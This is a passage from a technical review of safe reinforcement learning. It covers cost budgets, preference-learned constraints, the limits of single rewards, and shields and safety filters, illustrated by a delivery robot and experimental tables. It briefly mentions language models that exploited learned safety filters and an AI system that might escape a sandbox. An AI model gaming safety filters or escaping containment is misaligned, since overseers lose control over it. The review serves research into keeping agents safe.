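A limit on probability doesn't help here, because a ruined cabinet counts as just one bad run. The limit on the worst runs and the almost-sure limit of one vase both rule out the cabinet robot. The limit in the last row is so strict that the robot can satisfy it only by staying put. Some researchers go further and apply a limit to every step, even during training, for uses such as planetary exploration and medical treatment.

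Limits on probability are also hard to optimise directly. Wachi and colleagues describe a common substitute, limiting the expected number of unsafe events. This number is never smaller than the probability that at least one occurs, so the substitute is safe, but it can be much too strict. If each broken vase counts as one event, the expected number for the cabinet robot is 0.05, while the probability that any vase breaks is only 0.001.

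No choice of formula makes up for missing evidence. The cabinet robot has about a 37% chance of never hitting the cabinet in 1,000 training runs, and in that case the algorithm would estimate its cost as zero under every one of these limits.

### Choosing a budget the agent can meet

Someone still has to choose the budget. Ray and colleagues used 25 for every environment and robot, which allows an unsafe contact on 2.5% of steps. Roy and colleagues note that other researchers had to train an unconstrained agent first to see what range of costs was typical. They recommend costs that record whether a behaviour occurs at each step, so that the budget is a rate, such as being in lava at most 1% of the time. Designers can understand that rate without a trial run, though they still have to decide whether 1% is acceptable.

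The budget may also be impossible to meet. If the delivery robot has to deliver every parcel, even its safest policy breaks 0.01 vases per run, so it cannot meet a budget of 0.005. The multiplier then rises every round without limit, until the task reward hardly matters. The theory behind *CSPO* excludes such cases by assuming that some policy stays strictly below the budget. A budget of zero violates this assumption even for the original robot, which can meet the budget by staying put but cannot break fewer than zero vases.

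Roy and colleagues keep the multipliers from growing without limit by making all the weights sum to 1. This stabilizes training, but the agent still can't meet a budget that is impossible. Unlike a fixed penalty, a multiplier can provide a useful warning if it keeps rising, which may mean that the budget is impossible or only that the agent hasn't yet learned to meet it.

### Learning the constraint from people

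A more basic objection is that designers can't set a budget for a harm they haven't thought of. Critics say constraints just move the problem from the reward function to the cost function. Ray and colleagues accept that someone must specify the cost, but reply that algorithms can learn it from human judgements, just as they can learn rewards. They also expect a learned cost to be easier to reuse. A rule against hitting people applies whatever a robot is building, while a reward for assembling one product is of little use for assembling another.

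Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, try to learn both the cost and the budget. Their algorithm receives pairs of runs with a label for which is safer, and another label for whether each run is safe. It learns a cost score for which zero marks the boundary between safe and unsafe runs. The predicted probability that run A is safer than run B is

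1 / (1 + exp(score of A − score of B)),

which is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of learning from comparisons.

A limit on average cost depends on how bad each run is, but comparisons show only which of two runs is worse. Suppose nine runs have a cost of 0 and one has a cost of 100. The average is 10, which exceeds a limit of 5. A learned score of −1 for each of the nine good runs and +2 for the bad one ranks the runs correctly and puts each on the right side of zero. But the average score is −0.7, so the agent appears to be within the limit. Li and colleagues argue that this error is typical because one accident often leads to others, making a few runs far worse than the rest.

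They correct for it by training the model to score unsafe runs above zero by a margin, which they call a dead zone. The table compares their method with two earlier ways of learning the constraint, and with a Lagrangian method that was given the true cost and budget. Both tasks are simulated navigation. The true cost is in brackets.

| Method | Return on Goal (budget 20) | Return on Button (budget 40) |
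|---|---|---|
| True cost and budget known | 23.5 (20.7) | 9.0 (38.3) |
| Learned, with dead zone | 23.4 (18.5) | 8.7 (37.5) |
| Learned, standard Bradley–Terry | 24.3 (27.0) | 9.0 (50.8) |
| Learned, each step safe or unsafe (RLSF) | 5.8 (8.2) | −2.0 (4.3) |

The standard model learned a constraint that was too loose, and RLSF learned one so strict that the agent achieved little. With the dead zone, the agent's results were close to those with the true constraint. A dead zone with a margin of 1 worked well on Goal, but a margin of 2 made the agent too cautious. The algorithm also needed some new labels during training. Without them, the cost on Goal rose to 22.7, exceeding the budget.

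These results probably overstate how well the method works, because Li and colleagues assume that the labels contain no mistakes. In their setup a run counts as safe if its true cost is within the budget, so on Goal a person would have to tell a run with a cost of 19 from one with a cost of 21. Their proof that training converges also relies on the multiplier changing more slowly than the policy, the arrangement Szepesvári warned against. A learned cost is also a proxy, so an agent may find unsafe behaviour that the learned cost scores as safe. A later section describes language models that exploited learned safety filters in this way.

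## Can every safety requirement be expressed as a single reward?

No fixed penalty for broken vases makes the delivery robot prefer the mixture of routes that its budget allows. A cleverer reward function might, since designers can attach rewards to any state or action. If a suitable reward function always existed, constraints would be convenient but unnecessary.

Many researchers have assumed some version of the reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, proposed in 2004. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists it as one of three dogmas that have shaped the field.

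Whether the hypothesis is true depends on what counts as a reward and what it means to express a goal. Rewards are usually Markov, meaning they depend only on the current step, not on what happened earlier.

### What it means to express a task

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, consider three ways to define a task:

- **A set of acceptable policies.** A reward function expresses the task if all the acceptable policies earn the highest possible expected return and all others earn less. In a weaker version, the acceptable policies may earn different amounts as long as each beats every unacceptable one.
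- **An ordering of policies.** Designers say which policies are better than which others, and the expected returns must agree.
- **An ordering of trajectories.** A trajectory is one particular sequence of states and actions. Designers might rank reaching the goal safely within thirty steps above merely getting halfway within twenty.

Abel and colleagues prove that, under each definition, there are tasks that no Markov reward expresses.

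For a small example, suppose the delivery robot passes through two corridors and can keep left or right in each. The designers don't mind which side it picks, but it must use the same side in both, so that people walking towards it know what to expect. Let l₁ and r₁ be the rewards for keeping left and right in the first corridor, and l₂ and r₂ those in the second. Whatever numbers the designers choose,

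(l₁ + l₂) + (r₁ + r₂) = (l₁ + r₂) + (r₁ + l₂).

The equation has the two acceptable policies on the left and the two unacceptable ones on the right. Both pairs have the same total, so the acceptable policies can't both score higher than the unacceptable ones. Discounting doesn't help, because it shrinks l₂ and r₂ by the same factor. Abel and colleagues use the mirror image of this task, in which an agent must choose a different action in each of two states. Another of their examples is always moving in the same direction on a grid.

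They also drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets could not be expressed as a reward. Real designers don't choose policies at random, so this shows that inexpressible sets are common mathematically but not that designers often want them. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) restates the theorem as if every finite environment contained an inexpressible set. That is too strong, since in an environment with a single state designers can give 1 point for each acceptable action and 0 for the rest.

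The 2021 work also includes an efficient algorithm that finds a reward function expressing a given task or shows that none exists. But the user must supply the acceptable policies and an exact model of the environment. For some tasks, each of several environments has a suitable reward function, but no single function works in all of them.

### One good policy is easy to reward

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that expressing a task as a reward is nearly trivial if the task is just one desired policy. If that policy is deterministic and stationary, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same state, designers can make it optimal by giving a reward of 0 for that action and −1 for any other.

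So a reward that sends the delivery robot down the long route always exists. But to write this reward, the designers must already know the right action in every state, in which case they could program the robot directly. It is also a poor guide for a robot that is still learning, because every wrong turn loses 1 point regardless of the harm it does. A robot that makes two harmless wrong turns loses 2 points, while one that turns into the vase loses 1.

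Training on complex problems usually finds a good policy rather than the best one, and the reward function determines which imperfect policies count as better. Skalse and Abate therefore define a task as an ordering of all policies, including those that choose actions randomly, and ask when a single reward produces exactly that ordering.

Like Skalse and colleagues' definition of hackability, this test includes policies that training would never produce. Skalse and Abate also leave open how much harm an approximate reward would do. But a single reward is limited under another definition too. Skalse and Abate cite a 2022 result by Shuwa Miura, who defined a task as a division of policies into good and bad, and proved that constrained problems can express strictly more such tasks than a single reward can.

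### Thresholds and priorities

Suppose designers have several reward functions, such as one for safety and one for deliveries, and a rule for combining them into one ordering of policies. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce the ordering only if the rule is equivalent to a weighted sum of the rewards. This is because expected return is a weighted sum of the rewards for each state and action, where each weight is how often the agent is expected to reach that state and take that action, with later visits discounted. If the single reward's expected return depends only on the returns from the separate rewards, it must be a weighted sum of them too.

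There are two natural ways to put safety ahead of the task. The first is to maximise the task reward among policies that meet a safety threshold. The second is to maximise safety and use the task reward only to break ties. Neither rule is a weighted sum of safety and task reward. The table shows how four policies for the delivery robot rank under each rule, with the threshold set at 0.05 broken vases per run.

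| Policy | Vases per run | Return | Rank with threshold | Rank with safety first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route 4/9 of the time, otherwise long | 0.05 | 3.78 | 1 | 3 |
| Long route | 0.01 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Short route | 0.10 | 6 | 4 | 4 |

Under any reward function, a robot that picks between the two routes at random earns a weighted average of their rewards, so it can't score higher than both. The threshold rule ranks this random choice above both routes, so no reward function can reproduce its ranking.

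The safety-first rule can't be expressed as a single reward either, but for a different reason. A penalty above 200 points per vase puts staying put, the long route and the short route in the right order. But a robot that takes the short route on 9.99% of runs and otherwise stays put breaks an average of 0.00999 vases per run, slightly fewer than the 0.01 on the long route. The safety-first rule therefore ranks it higher, even though its average return is only 0.6. For a single reward to give the same ranking, the penalty would have to exceed about 140,000 points per vase. If the robot takes the short route on 9.9999% of runs, the penalty has to exceed 14 million. The required penalty keeps growing as the robot's breakage rate approaches the long route's, so no finite penalty is large enough for every case.

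This second failure depends on comparing random policies. If designers care only about a finite list of policies, a large enough penalty reproduces the safety-first order. The threshold rule can fail even without randomness. Suppose each run has two legs, each with a short and a long route that carry the usual risks, and the budget is 0.12 vases per run. Taking one short route and one long route stays within the budget (0.11), but taking two short routes doesn't (0.20). To make the robot prefer one short route to none, whichever leg the short route is on, the reward must favour the short route on both legs. The robot then scores best by taking both short routes, which exceeds the budget.

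Skalse and Abate's exceptions are cases in which the rule makes little difference. A threshold can be expressed as a single reward if every policy meets it, if no policy can exceed it, or if the safety and task rewards already rank all policies the same way. Skalse and Abate prove similar results for maximising whichever objective scores lowest, and for meeting as many thresholds as possible.

### Aversion to risk

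Designers may prefer a policy that reliably earns 5 points to one that earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise, although the second averages 5.5. Economists usually describe this preference with a concave utility function, under which each extra point is worth less than the one before. If utility is the square root of the points earned, the reliable policy is worth √5 ≈ 2.24 and the second is worth ½ × √11 ≈ 1.66.

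Skalse and Abate prove that the square root cannot be built into the reward function so that an agent avoids gambles simply by maximising the new total. Their proof applies when the discount factor is at least 0.5, as it nearly always is in practice. If two Markov rewards rank all possible sequences of states and actions in the same way, one total equals the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant. Square roots, logarithms and the other standard formulas for risk aversion do not have this form.

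A concave utility makes the value of a step depend on how much reward the agent has already earned, whereas a Markov reward gives the same amount for the same step every time. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which an agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between an action worth 0 and one worth 1. If its designers penalize variance in the total heavily enough, the agent should choose the opposite of what it received, so that its total is always 1. When the two first rewards are equally likely, the penalty must exceed 2 points per unit of variance. But an agent can't follow that policy if its state doesn't include the first reward.

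Under the theorem, designers can still make an agent cautious about a particular disaster, for example by subtracting 2,500 points instead of 50 for knocking over a cabinet of 50 vases. But they can't penalize a broken vase more heavily because others broke earlier in the run, unless the state records those breakages. Skalse and Abate also count sequences that may be impossible in a given environment. If the agent can reach each state in only one way, the state reveals the whole history, and a suitable reward can exist.

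### What the agent could have done

Some safety requirements concern what an agent can do. For example, a designer might want a robot to always be able to return to its starting point, whether or not it ever does. Skalse and Abate call such requirements modal, after the philosophical term for facts about what is possible or necessary.

Suppose the delivery robot goes through a door that opens from both sides in one building but locks behind the robot in another. The state and action are the same in both buildings, but the reward should penalise the action only in the second. Designers who know the building can list every point of no return and penalise the robot for reaching one. Skalse and Abate prove that a suitable reward exists for any one known environment, but that for most modal tasks no single reward works in every environment.

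The second half of this theorem is true almost by definition, since they exclude in advance the modal tasks that one reward captures everywhere. The argument depends more on their claim that listing dead ends by hand defeats the purpose of a method meant for unknown environments. That claim is persuasive for a robot that will work in many unfamiliar buildings, but less so for one that will work only in a single mapped warehouse.

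Modal requirements could also provide a safety margin. If a danger is greater in reality than in simulation, a robot that learned to avoid only the dangerous states may come too close to them. One that learned to avoid states from which it could quickly reach danger has more room for error. Skalse and Abate sketch an algorithm in which the agent learns how easily it could return from each state and receives less reward where it couldn't return, but they didn't build or test it. A later section describes measures of side effects that rely on similar ideas.

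### The axioms behind a single reward

These results show particular requirements that a reward can't express. Bowling and colleagues instead ask what all the expressible goals have in common. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between lotteries, where each lottery gives probabilities to different histories of what the agent observes and does. They prove that a Markov reward can represent the preferences if and only if these five axioms hold:

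- **Completeness.** The designers can compare any two lotteries, even if they call it a tie.
- **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence.** If A is at least as good as B, this stays true when both are mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportion.
- **Continuity.** If A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
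- **Temporal γ-indifference.** Adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends only on that step.

The first four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. They guarantee that every complete history can be assigned a number. Designers could use the change in this number at each step as the agent's reward, but that reward might depend on everything that has happened so far. The fifth axiom removes that dependence. The same-side rule violates this axiom, because keeping left in the second corridor is better after keeping left in the first and worse after keeping right.

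A safety budget violates independence. With a budget of 0.05 broken vases per run, the designers prefer the long route because the short one breaks too many. If each route is mixed equally with staying put, the short-route mixture breaks 0.05 vases per run and returns 3, while the long-route mixture breaks 0.005 and returns 1. Both mixtures are within the budget, so the designers prefer the short-route mixture for its higher return.

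The budget also violates continuity. The designers prefer the 4/9 mixture in the table to the long route, and the long route to the short one. Continuity requires that some combination of the 4/9 mixture and the short route be exactly as good as the long route. But the 4/9 mixture already uses the whole budget, so adding any amount of the short route exceeds it and makes the combination worse than the long route. With none added, the mixture is better than the long route, so no combination is equally good. Bowling and colleagues' example for continuity contains a mistake, since the outcome they call infeasible meets the constraint in their table. The delivery robot still shows that their claim is right.

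In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2026) argue that limits cause the trouble in expressing requirements as a single reward, as when an animal gathers food while keeping its risk of death below a set level. Adding a safe option can bring a forbidden strategy back within the limit. Having several aims doesn't cause the same trouble, because a fixed formula can merge them into one number.

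One could take this as a criticism of budgets rather than rewards. It is odd to forbid the short route but accept a coin toss between the short route and doing nothing, since the vase is in just as much danger whenever the robot takes the short route. The policy may suit a company that replaces vases out of an annual fund, but it would hardly reassure the owner of an irreplaceable one. Few designers can think that 0.050 vases per run is fine and 0.051 is intolerable. So when a requirement doesn't fit into a single reward, the designers may sometimes need to reconsider the requirement. Bowling and colleagues state the conditions under which the reward hypothesis holds, but neither affirm nor reject it.

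### Ways around the limits

The simplest remedy is to include more of the past in the state. If the state records which side the robot used in the first corridor, an ordinary reward can penalise switching sides. If it records whether the robot has already taken a short route, the reward can penalise a second one. Bowling and colleagues note that this also works in their variance example.

The drawback of adding memory is that the agent has more situations to learn about. After 20 choices between two options there are over a million possible histories, and the number doubles with every further choice. A short summary of the history is often enough, but the designers have to know what to include. More memory also doesn't help with a limit on the average number of breakages, because that average is taken across runs and can't be calculated from the history of a single run.

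Another remedy is to keep changing the reward during training. In *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) study problems in which the objective is a convex function of how often the agent visits each state and takes each action. Suppose a security robot should divide its time equally between two wings of a building. If a and b are the shares of time it spends in each, its designers can ask it to minimise a² + b², which is smallest when both are one half. No fixed reward makes an equal split the only optimal policy. If one wing gives more reward, the robot stays there, and if both give the same, every split is equally good.

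Zahavy and colleagues turn the problem into a game between two algorithms. One trains the robot on the current reward, and the other then changes the reward. In this example, the second algorithm can set each wing's reward to −2 times the robot's average share of time there so far. If the robot spends the first round in the east wing, the reward becomes −2 in that wing and 0 in the west wing, so the robot moves west. Over many rounds, the robot's average share of time evens out between the wings. Constrained problems are a special case, in which changing the reward amounts to adjusting the Lagrange multiplier.

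However, the guarantee covers only the average of all the policies produced during training. Under the last policy, the robot might still spend all its time in one wing, so designers have to mix the policies or calculate a new one from the average visits. The second algorithm also has to estimate how often the robot visits each state. If it doesn't reuse data from earlier rounds, halving the final error takes about eight times as many runs. Zahavy and colleagues conjecture that reusing the data would reduce this to four times as many.

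The third remedy is to use several numbers instead of one. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) drop the continuity axiom but keep independence. Building on a 1954 theorem by Melvin Hausner, they show that the reward then becomes a list of numbers in order of priority. The agent compares two policies by the first number and uses the second only to break ties. Such objectives are called lexicographic because dictionaries order words the same way. The paper also proposes a "Safety First" axiom, under which any chance of disaster, however small, is worse than any outcome without disaster. Two numbers are then enough, one for the probability of avoiding disaster and one for the task.

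Unlike a budget, a lexicographic objective never requires the agent to act at random, and the same policy is best from every starting state. The proof assumes that the agent discounts every number on the list, so it does not strictly cover the paper's own safety model, in which a disaster counts equally whenever it happens.

The main drawback is that no gain on the task can justify any extra risk, so the delivery robot would stay put. Another problem arises when the agent has to estimate risks from experience. Two equally safe routes will almost never have exactly the same estimated risk, so chance differences in the data would decide between them and the task reward would hardly matter. Earlier algorithms avoided this by allowing some slack in each objective, but then designers must again decide how much risk to accept.

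Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that objectives that can't be traded off may be uncommon in practice and remain difficult to optimise. One use they suggest is keeping an AI system inside a sandbox, a closed environment from which it can't affect the outside world. A strict priority on containment would suit this if the system had useful work that carried no risk of escape, but if all its useful work carried some risk, the system would do none of it.

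## Can safety rules be enforced outside the reward?

Penalties and average-cost budgets work through training, so they give little protection until the agent has learned from them. Designers can also put a separate component between the agent and its environment to check each action against a fixed rule and block or replace any action that would break it. Computer scientists call this component a shield, and control engineers call it a safety filter. The reward function can then cover only the task.

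Designers have to write the rule in a form that a computer can check. They often use linear temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for verifying computer systems. It adds operators for time to ordinary logic, including G ("always"), F ("eventually") and X ("at the next step"). Two simple rules look like this:

- **Never enter the unsafe region:** G(not unsafe)
- **After a warning, eventually stop:** G(warning → F stop)

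A robot breaks the rule "never enter this region" the moment it enters. But no finite record can prove that a robot has broken the rule "eventually stop after a warning", because a robot that drives on might still stop later.

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, build shields only for rules that an agent breaks at a definite moment. With "eventually stop", there is no last moment at which a shield would have to step in. Designers can create one by adding a deadline, such as stopping within three steps of a warning:

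G(warning → (X stop or XX stop or XXX stop))

### How to build a shield

One of Alshiekh and colleagues' examples is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The agent's task is to save energy, but the shield deals only with these rules. Building it takes five steps:

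1. Translate the rules into an automaton, a simple machine that changes state as events happen. Here it keeps track of how recently the valve switched, and it has an error state for a broken rule.
2. Describe the environment with a rough model that lists what could happen after each action, but not how likely it is.
3. Combine the two into a game in which the agent chooses actions and the environment chooses any outcome that the model allows. The tank's game has 602 states.
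4. Work backwards from the error state. Mark every state from which the environment can force an error whatever the agent does, then every state from which it can force the game into a marked state, and so on until there is nothing left to mark. From the unmarked states, called the winning region, the agent can keep the rules for ever.
5. At each step, allow only actions that are certain to lead to another state in the winning region.

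For the tank, the shield blocks opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. It has to act this early because, at 94 litres, three seconds of inflow at 2 litres per second could fill the tank to 100 before the valve is allowed to close.

The shield can give the agent a list of permitted actions to choose from, or it can let the agent choose and replace any unsafe choice. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that both versions enforce the rules in any environment that fits the model. They also prove that the shield is no stricter than necessary. It blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the model, that action could lead to a violation the agent can no longer prevent.

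In their experiments, a simulated car with a shield never crashed and learned faster than one without, which was still hitting walls at the end of training. The shield took two seconds to compute. In a grid world with bombs, the shielded agent reached the top score, but an agent given a large penalty instead of a shield never did.

### Allowing some risk

Like the ban on risky routes, a shield of this kind would stop the delivery robot, because the game lets the environment choose any possible outcome, however unlikely. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), who include several of the method's inventors, acknowledge in their review *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that this worst-case view may be too conservative. They recommend using probabilities for cases such as sensors that rarely fail, where ignoring failures would be reckless but assuming them all the time would be useless.

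Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, compare each action's risk with the lowest risk available. An action's risk is the probability of a violation if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield allows an action if

δ × its risk ≤ the lowest risk of any available action,

where δ is a number from 0 to 1, and a larger δ makes the shield stricter. If the delivery robot has to deliver, the lowest risk is the long route's 0.01. With δ = 0.95, the long route passes because 0.0095 is below 0.01, and the shield blocks the short route because 0.095 is above it. But if the robot is allowed to stay put, the lowest risk is 0, and for any δ above 0 the shield again blocks both routes.

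*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) adapts the definition to allow any action whose probability of staying safe is at least λ times that of the safest action. This gives a different answer for the delivery robot.

| Action | Probability of safety | Ratio of risks, δ = 0.95 | Ratio of safety, λ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 1.00 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Long route | 0.99 | Blocked | Allowed |
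| Short route | 0.90 | Blocked | Blocked |

Jansen and colleagues chose a relative test because in some situations every action is dangerous, and a fixed limit could then block them all. A relative test always allows at least the safest action. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines the two approaches. Its shield applies a fixed limit when at least one action meets it, and otherwise allows only actions that are nearly as safe as the safest one.

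Jansen and colleagues tested their shield on the video game Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. They learned how the ghosts move by observing them, then calculated the risk of each move the player could make over the next ten steps. The table shows the share of games won during 300 games of training.

| Maze | Ghosts | Won without shield | Won with shield |
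|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 0% | 0% |

The shield helped a great deal in the small mazes. With three or four ghosts, looking ten steps ahead was not enough to keep the player from being surrounded, although the player's average score still rose. The comparison also favours the shield because the shield had a model of the ghosts, while the unshielded agent had to learn about them by getting caught.

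### Small risks add up

A probabilistic shield that judges each action separately may allow too much risk overall. Könighofer and colleagues describe an agent that takes four steps. At each step it can choose a safe action or one with a 10% risk of disaster, and its total risk must not exceed 10%. A shield that ignores past risk allows the risky action at every step, because the agent could take it once, choose only safe actions afterwards, and add no more than 10% risk from that point. If the agent takes the risky action all four times, its total risk is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

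Keeping a record of past risk helps, but only partly. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that for any risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an environment in which no shield, even with such a record, can enforce the limit without interfering with some acceptable policy.

Their argument also applies to the delivery robot. Suppose it starts at the east or the west door with equal probability. At each door it can take a safe corridor or an unsafe one, where it is certain to break the vase, and the designers accept a breakage probability of 0.5. A robot that takes the unsafe corridor from only one door meets the limit, but one that takes it from both always breaks the vase. When the robot starts at the east door, the shield has no information about what it would have done at the west door. If the shield allows the unsafe corridor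 at both doors, it doesn't enforce the limit, and if it blocks the corridor at either door, it interferes with a robot that takes the corridor only from that door and so was within the limit.

The conflict disappears if the limit is zero, because the bad corridor is then unacceptable from either door. With any other limit, designers have to give up either some of the agent's freedom or the safety guarantee. Heck and colleagues' "pessimistic" shield assumes the worst about what the agent would do elsewhere. It is safe, but in their experiments it allowed only the actions that the strictest shield allowed. Their "optimistic" shield assumes the best and blocks very little, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent stays within the limit.

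A third approach is to decide in advance where the agent may take risks, for example only at the east door. Heck and colleagues start with a strict shield and go through records of the agent's choices one at a time, allowing each choice if the worst case stays within the limit. The resulting shields were safe and much less restrictive, but building them can require very many records. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a risk allowance to the agent's state and proves that any policy acting on this enlarged state meets the overall limit.

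### Safety filters for a drone

A drone can set each motor to any thrust within a range, rather than choosing from a short list of actions. Safety filters for such machines usually change an unsafe command to the nearest safe one. Some use a control barrier function, which assigns each state a number, and treat a state as safe if its number is above a threshold. Others, called predictive filters, simulate the next few moments and check that the machine can still reach a state from which it can remain safe. Language-model developers also use filters, covered in a later section, but these are usually learned and have no comparable proof.

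Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, trained a simulated drone to fly a figure of eight within limits on its position, speed and tilt. They made three changes to ordinary training. A predictive filter corrected unsafe commands, the agent lost reward in proportion to the squared size of each correction, and every run began in a state the filter had certified as safe. For comparison, they trained other agents without the filter, some with a fixed penalty for each violation. The highest possible return was 250.

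| Training | Training steps with a violation | Return, filter on | Return, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 82.8% | 200 | 222 |
| No filter, violation penalty 0.1 | 67.0% | 210 | 222 |
| Filter, correction penalty 0.1 | 0.23% | 213 | 11 |
| Filter, correction penalty 1 | 0.22% | 214 | 31 |
| Filter, correction penalty 10 | 0.22% | 211 | 211 |

Without the filter, the drone broke a limit on at least 67% of training steps, whatever violation penalty the researchers tried. With the filter, it broke a limit on about one step in 450. These violations happened because the researchers had softened the limits inside the filter so that it could always find a command. The task probably made the contrast larger than usual, because the position limits were 5% smaller than the figure of eight, so a drone that followed the path perfectly would have broken them. The researchers also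 tried Constrained Policy Optimization, the budget method from an earlier section, but it didn't learn the task.

The last column shows how much an agent can depend on its filter. With a correction penalty of 1, the return fell from 214 to 31 when the researchers switched the filter off. A penalty of 10 prevented this loss, but every agent still broke some limits without the filter. Alshiekh and colleagues also conclude that a shield that corrects actions must stay on after training. If the agent earns the normal reward when the shield replaces an unsafe action, the reward does not discourage it from choosing such actions.

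Penalising corrections also helps the agent learn. Suppose a filter caps a drone's tilt at 10 degrees. Commands of 11 and 60 degrees then have the same result and earn the same reward, so the agent can't tell which was further from safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) calls this "action aliasing". A penalty that grows with the correction gives the two commands different rewards, but designers then have to choose another penalty weight. In the drone experiment, a weight of 100 reduced the return to 202. A poor choice is less dangerous than with an ordinary penalty, because the filter still blocks unsafe commands.

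### When the model is wrong

A shield's proof holds only for environments that fit its model. In the water tank, the 93-litre limit depends on an inflow of at most 2 litres per second. If the pipe can deliver 3, the shield is too loose, because it allows opening the valve at 93 litres, which could add 9 litres and flood the room. If the engineers know only that the inflow is at most 4 litres per second, the shield has to block opening the valve above 87 litres, which is too strict if the true maximum is 2.

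Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues had to make this choice when they moved from simulation to a real drone. They measured how far the drone strayed from their model's predictions, and the largest error was 0.127. Because there were many outliers, they designed the filter for errors of up to 0.052 (the average plus three standard deviations). This is a sensible way to avoid an overcautious filter, but the formal guarantee doesn't cover the largest errors they measured.

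Designers who estimate their model from data can allow for uncertainty in the estimates. The shield in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a range for each probability and assumes the worst value in it. Suppose the delivery robot's records show 1 broken vase in 100 long trips. At 95% confidence, the true risk could be nearly 5%, so a shield with a 2% limit would block the long route. With 10 broken vases in 1,000 trips, the upper estimate drops to about 1.7%, and the shield would allow the route. Vases broke on 1% of trips in both cases, so the shield is stricter in the first only because it has less data.

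Large environments are also a problem. Könighofer and colleagues say current methods can handle billions of states, but real applications may need far more. Designers can often shrink the model by leaving out whatever doesn't affect safety. For one Pac-Man maze, this cut the number of states from about 10⁵⁰ to 10¹². Jansen and colleagues still had to calculate the shield piece by piece, which took over five hours for the largest maze.

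Even with an accurate model, a shield prevents only the harms that its rule covers.

### Can an agent learn the rule without a model?

Designers who have no model could make the rule itself the objective and train the agent to maximise the probability of keeping it. A standard guarantee for a learning algorithm is that it will, with high probability, find a nearly optimal policy after a finite number of interactions. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) prove that this guarantee is possible only for rules that are always settled within some fixed number of steps. That excludes both "eventually stop" and "never enter the unsafe region".

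Their explanation uses two environments. In both, the agent waits in a room and can press one of two buttons at each step. One button has a tiny probability p of moving the agent to a safe place for good, and the other has the same probability of moving it to an unsafe place for good. Otherwise nothing happens. The only difference between the environments is that the buttons are swapped, and the agent doesn't know which environment it is in.

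If p is one in a billion, an agent that presses buttons a million times has only about a 0.1% chance of seeing anything happen, so it will almost certainly have to guess which button is safe. The right button never leads to the unsafe place, but an agent that presses the wrong one forever is certain to end up there. However much practice the designers allow, p could be small enough to make it useless.

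A time limit on the rule removes the difficulty. If the rule covers only the next 1,000 steps, the wrong button has about a one-in-a-million chance of leading to the unsafe place, so a wrong guess hardly matters. Könighofer and colleagues recommend similar limits for probabilistic shields, such as the length of a mission or the life of a battery, because even a very unlikely failure is almost certain to happen over unlimited time.

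The theorem is about the worst case, and designers often know enough to rule that case out. If they know that p is at least one in a thousand, an agent that presses buttons 10,000 times has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of seeing nothing. A shield for a "never" rule also avoids the problem, because its designers supply the missing knowledge in the model. Agents may still learn such rules in practice, but Yang and colleagues' result shows that a guarantee needs either a deadline or some prior knowledge of the environment.

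*Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) presents a method that needs no model, though its guarantee is weaker. Like a shield, it turns the rule into an automaton and keeps safety separate from the task reward, but it learns from experience which actions are safe. For each action, the agent estimates the smallest safety margin it will have from then on, where a negative margin means a violation. It then picks the action with the highest expected reward among those with a positive estimate.

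They compared it with two earlier methods on simulated robots that had to reach a goal without entering an unsafe region. One method subtracts 1,000 points for every unsafe step, and the other ends the run at the first violation. The table shows how often the trained robots succeeded.

| Robot | Learned safety estimate | Penalty of 1,000 | Ending the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point that moves on a plane | 100% | 0% | 3.8% |
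| Quadcopter | 95.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% |
| Four-legged robot | 85.0% | 8.8% | 3.8% |

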